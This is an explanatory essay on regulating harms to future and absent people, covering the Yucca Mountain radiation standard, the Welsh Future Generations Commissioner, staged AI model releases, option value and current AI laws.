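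For greenhouse gases, economists have generally found that prices do better than limits on emissions. One year's emissions add little to the stock already in the air, so the harm per ton hardly changes with how much is emitted that year. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer estimated that a price would produce several times the expected net benefit of a limit.

### The price implied by a limit

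A limit on risk implies a dollar figure for an injury, even if the regulator never states one. Suppose a regulator forbids any chatbot release that adds more than 1 in a million to each user's risk of injury. With 100 million users, a version just over this limit would injure about 100 people. If that version would earn $300 million, blocking it costs $3 million for each injury prevented. If it would earn $3 billion, the same limit costs $30 million per injury. An economist could object that the regulator has still chosen a price, and a different one for each product.

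Someone who thinks people have a right not to face certain risks could reply that consistent prices were never the aim. A limit may also last longer than money set aside for later generations. Kysar gives the example of Chicago's lakefront, which planners long ago designated as common ground, to stay "Forever Open, Clear, and Free of Any Buildings". Two other law professors, Samida and Weisbach, had suggested that later generations can undo one such gift as easily as another. Kysar answers that the designation changed how people in Chicago think about the land, so that building on it now seems like taking something that belongs to their descendants. This is plausible, but the lakefront is a single well-known success, and people tend to forget the rules that failed.

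### A radiation limit for the next million years

The American standard for burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada covers people who will live thousands of years from now. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency limited the radiation dose anyone could receive from the waste to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

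Congress had told EPA to follow the National Academy of Sciences' advice on Yucca Mountain. The Academy recommended judging the site at the time of greatest risk within the period when its geology was predictable, which it put at about a million years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down EPA's 10,000-year cut-off because it departed from that advice. The agency stresses that the court did not find the radiation limit itself too weak (EPA). *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the original limit and added one of 100 millirem a year from year 10,000 to year 1,000,000.

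It chose a fixed end date partly to prevent endless argument about when the highest dose would occur. It also considered how the site would change. The nearest significant fault moves about 0.02 millimetres a year. That adds up to 20 centimetres in 10,000 years but 20 metres in a million, which is enough to undermine the scientific basis for the forecasts.

Nobody knows who will live near Yucca Mountain, so the rule is written to protect a hypothetical person. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), this person lives above the most contaminated groundwater, drinks two litres of it a day, and has the diet and lifestyle of Amargosa Valley's present residents. The Department of Energy, which would run the site, must forecast changes in geology and climate but assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they are. The Academy had found no scientific basis for predicting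 human behaviour thousands of years ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*. The department must also calculate what happens if someone looking for water drills through a decayed waste container without noticing.

The invented person stands in for the future people who would bear the harm. The limit protects whoever turns out to drink from that well, so it doesn't matter that burying the waste may affect who is born. Regulators can also apply the limit without a discount rate. At 2 percent a year, they would divide a death in 10,000 years by about 10⁸⁶, and no amount of leaking waste would justify spending a dollar today. The limit is the same in year 9,999 as in year 1, but in year 10,001 it allows nearly seven times as much radiation.

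There is little evidence about how well the standard protects anyone, because the project stalled after 2010 and no waste has gone into the mountain. The licensing authority judges compliance by the average dose across many simulations, and asks for a "reasonable expectation" of compliance rather than proof. The standard does show that a legislature can give people in the distant future legal protection, and that a court may enforce it when a government agency tries to shorten it. But the protection came from living members of Congress, who could repeal it.

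### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

A trustee can respond to decisions that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. In *Future Generations*, Hubacek and Mauerhofer (2008) draw on the economist Emilio Padilla to describe what such an institution would need, including the power to sanction those who endanger the rights of future people and to arrange compensation.

Wales created a trustee with much weaker powers, who can object on behalf of future people and require an answer but cannot refuse consent. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 set up a Future Generations Commissioner to guard future generations' ability to meet their needs. The official notes on the Act, *Sections 20 to 22*, explain that the Commissioner may review whether a public body is taking account of the long-term effects of its actions, and may then recommend a different course. The body must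 take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course.

The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, used this review power twice in a seven-year term, according to Senedd Research's *Back to the Future Generations Commissioner*. In 2020 she examined how nine public bodies bought goods and services. At the start of her last year, she began a review of how the Welsh Government was applying the Act.

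Her best-known dispute was over the M4 relief road, a proposed 14-mile motorway around Newport, which she argued was incompatible with the Act. *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* (Clark, 2018) reports that the government told a public inquiry in 2018 that her criticism was "wholly unwarranted". In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Response to M4 report findings* mentions her objection alongside his decision, but this doesn't establish that her objection led to it. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) reports that later that month she arranged a meeting with the government about "fundamental differences" in how they interpreted the Act, which suggests that the government had not accepted her interpretation when it rejected the road.

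The people a trustee represents cannot dismiss her for doing the job badly. In asbestos bankruptcies, the lawyer who negotiates for future claimants will face some of them once they fall ill. People who live in Wales in 2150 will never be able to complain to Sophie Howe, who was appointed Commissioner by the Welsh Government she was supposed to criticise. The Commissioner also cannot make the government obey, as courts can. This weakens one possible defence of such trustees, that judges also protect people who cannot vote them out and do it better because they are independent.

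In March 2026 a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published its own assessment of the Act. Derek Walker, Howe's successor as Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, welcomed the committee's support for formally reviewing and strengthening the law in *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter*. *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), since published by his office, proposes new ways for the Senedd itself to consider the long term.

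Hubacek and Mauerhofer doubt that a guardian is enough. They prefer to have the people affected by a plan work out together what they value, although future people cannot take part in that either.

### Testing on some people before releasing to everyone

The chatbot firm could also release its new version in stages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who can give a new algorithm to a limited group, observe its effects, and then decide whether to release it to everyone. The algorithm may harm people who do not use it, for example by spreading false information, and this harm grows with the number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm, but it also causes more of it.

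The best size for the test is

test size = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

- N is the number of households.
- κ is the smallest test that is certain to reveal the risk.
- α is a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 0, the more a small test reveals.
- Λ is the value of being able to release the algorithm later if it proves safe, divided by the expected net cost of giving it to one more person now.

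Suppose (the figures are invented) that there are a million households, κ is 100,000 and α is one half. If Λ is 0.1 for society, the best test includes 25,000 people and has a 50 percent chance of revealing the risk. But the developer's own Λ is higher, because it bears only a tiny part of the harm to others and tends to be more optimistic about that harm. If its Λ is 0.16, it tests on 64,000 people and has an 80 percent chance of discovering the risk. The extra knowledge is useful but not worth the harm to everyone else.

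A private developer may therefore run too large a test. It may also run no test at all, because for some range of risks it would release to everyone immediately when society would want a test first. After a test, the developer may still go ahead with an algorithm that the results show to be harmful on balance.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' analysis, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs solves these problems completely if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. It fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, because the developer then expects to pay less. In the running example, a firm that believed the added risk was 1 in 400,000 would expect to owe $250 million after the injuries and would release the chatbot, even if the regulator was right that it would owe $500 million. The tax also fails if the harm is greater than the firm can pay.

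A tax charged in advance and based on the regulator's own estimate avoids the first of these problems at the final release. But an optimistic developer may still run too large a test, because it expects good results and so puts a high value on getting them. The regulator could correct the tax if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but the developer would have a reason to overstate its worries, because that would lower its tax.

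In the model, the regulator gets the best outcome by capping the size of the test, then approving or forbidding full release after seeing the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the policy works even if the developer could not pay for the damage from a disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could achieve the same outcome by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong test size, though Kaplow and Shavell would point out that such a tax is effectively a limit.

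The result depends on a competent regulator who wants what is best for society. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that large firms may capture the regulator, that harms are hard to measure and that the cost of complying could discourage innovation. They mention two fields that already use similar methods. Britain's financial regulator has let firms try new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators now run such schemes. Governments have also approved trials of self-driving cars in particular areas. Guerreiro and colleagues report that these trials produce useful information, but do not say how much harm the trials have prevented.

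For the chatbot, the main difficulty is κ. A trial would need at least 80 million people to have an even chance of detecting the added risk, so it would be almost as large as the release. A regulator would have to base approval on evidence that arrives sooner, such as warning signs in conversations or laboratory research into how the injury happens.

### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the new chatbot adds no risk of injury and a 25 percent chance that it adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 injuries costing $1 billion. The expected added risk is 1 in 400,000, and the expected cost is $250 million. The release would earn $300 million, so it seems worthwhile.

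Now suppose outside researchers will settle the question in a year, whether or not the firm releases the chatbot. If the firm waits, it loses a third of its gain but can cancel the release if their findings are bad.

| Choice | No added risk (75%) | Added risk (25%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | $300 million | −$700 million | $50 million |
| Release now and withdraw after a year if harmful | $300 million | −$233 million | $167 million |
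| Wait a year, then decide | $200 million | $0 | $150 million |

If the firm cannot withdraw the chatbot, as with an open-weight model, waiting is worth $100 million more than releasing it now. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not show this because it only compares the benefits and harms of immediate release. If the firm can withdraw the chatbot, releasing it now is slightly better than waiting, but up to 333 people would be injured in the first year.

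A tax can give the firm a reason to wait if the government will adjust the rate to new evidence. The firm would then expect to make $150 million by waiting and $50 million from a release it could not reverse. If the government permanently fixed the tax at $2.50 per user, the firm would gain nothing by learning the truth and would release immediately.

All this assumes that people can learn about the harms without releasing the product. If the chatbot's injuries can be discovered only after release, waiting a year provides no information about them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite two earlier papers that reach different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman found a reason to delay when uncertainty about disasters resolves over time. Gans argued that faster adoption may be better if people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it and can reverse the adoption.

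### What current AI rules require

Existing AI laws use parts of the two-stage policy. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include risks to public health and to society as a whole, so the duties can apply even when no one can identify a victim. Developers must also report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

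Neither law requires a regulator to approve such a model's test results before its release. The developer still decides whether to release it, although European authorities can intervene afterwards. In the economic model of Guerreiro and colleagues, this leaves the problem of optimistic developers partly unsolved, because a developer may interpret the same results more favourably than the public would.

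A model can also apply a rule each time it answers someone. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Suppose a million people ask the same question, the answer is worth $2 to each of them, and it helps one of them do $1 million of harm. Answering does more good than harm, because the benefits total $2 million. If the harm were $100 million, the model should refuse everyone, even though almost all of them mean well. Harm to other people counts even if they are not present and never use the product. But the model has to estimate who is asking and how much harm could follow, and its developer has to train it to act on that estimate reliably.

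### People who would have benefited

The running example has mostly left out what users gain beyond the price they pay. If each gained $8, a regulator that blocked the release would prevent $300 million of harm but deprive the 60 million future users of $480 million in benefits. These users are as absent from the decision as the people the release would injure, and many are the same people.

Including these benefits also changes the case for waiting. Even with an added risk of 1 in 100,000, the release would cause $1 billion of harm but bring the firm and its users $1.1 billion in gains. Comparing total gains and losses therefore favors release whatever the researchers find, so their findings have no option value. A year's delay would cost about $283 million on average.

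People who miss out on a benefit are often even harder to identify than statistical victims. Someone harmed by a chatbot may have a saved conversation to show a court, but someone who would have seen a doctor at an unreleased chatbot's urging will never know. This could make regulators too cautious, because they can expect angry families and hearings if they approve a harmful product but may hear only from the maker if they block a useful one. The Yucca Mountain standard has a similar gap, because it limits radiation from that site but doesn't count the risk of leaving the waste where it is now.

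But absent beneficiaries, unlike absent victims, have someone with a reason to argue for them, because the firm expects future users to pay for what they like. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer can charge users the full value they expect from the algorithm, so its profit includes everything they expect to gain. Real firms capture only part of that value, and they will neglect benefits that nobody pays for, such as a cheaper model that helps people too poor to subscribe. To correct for this, a regulator would have to estimate the lost benefits as well as the harm, and the people affected couldn't confirm either estimate.
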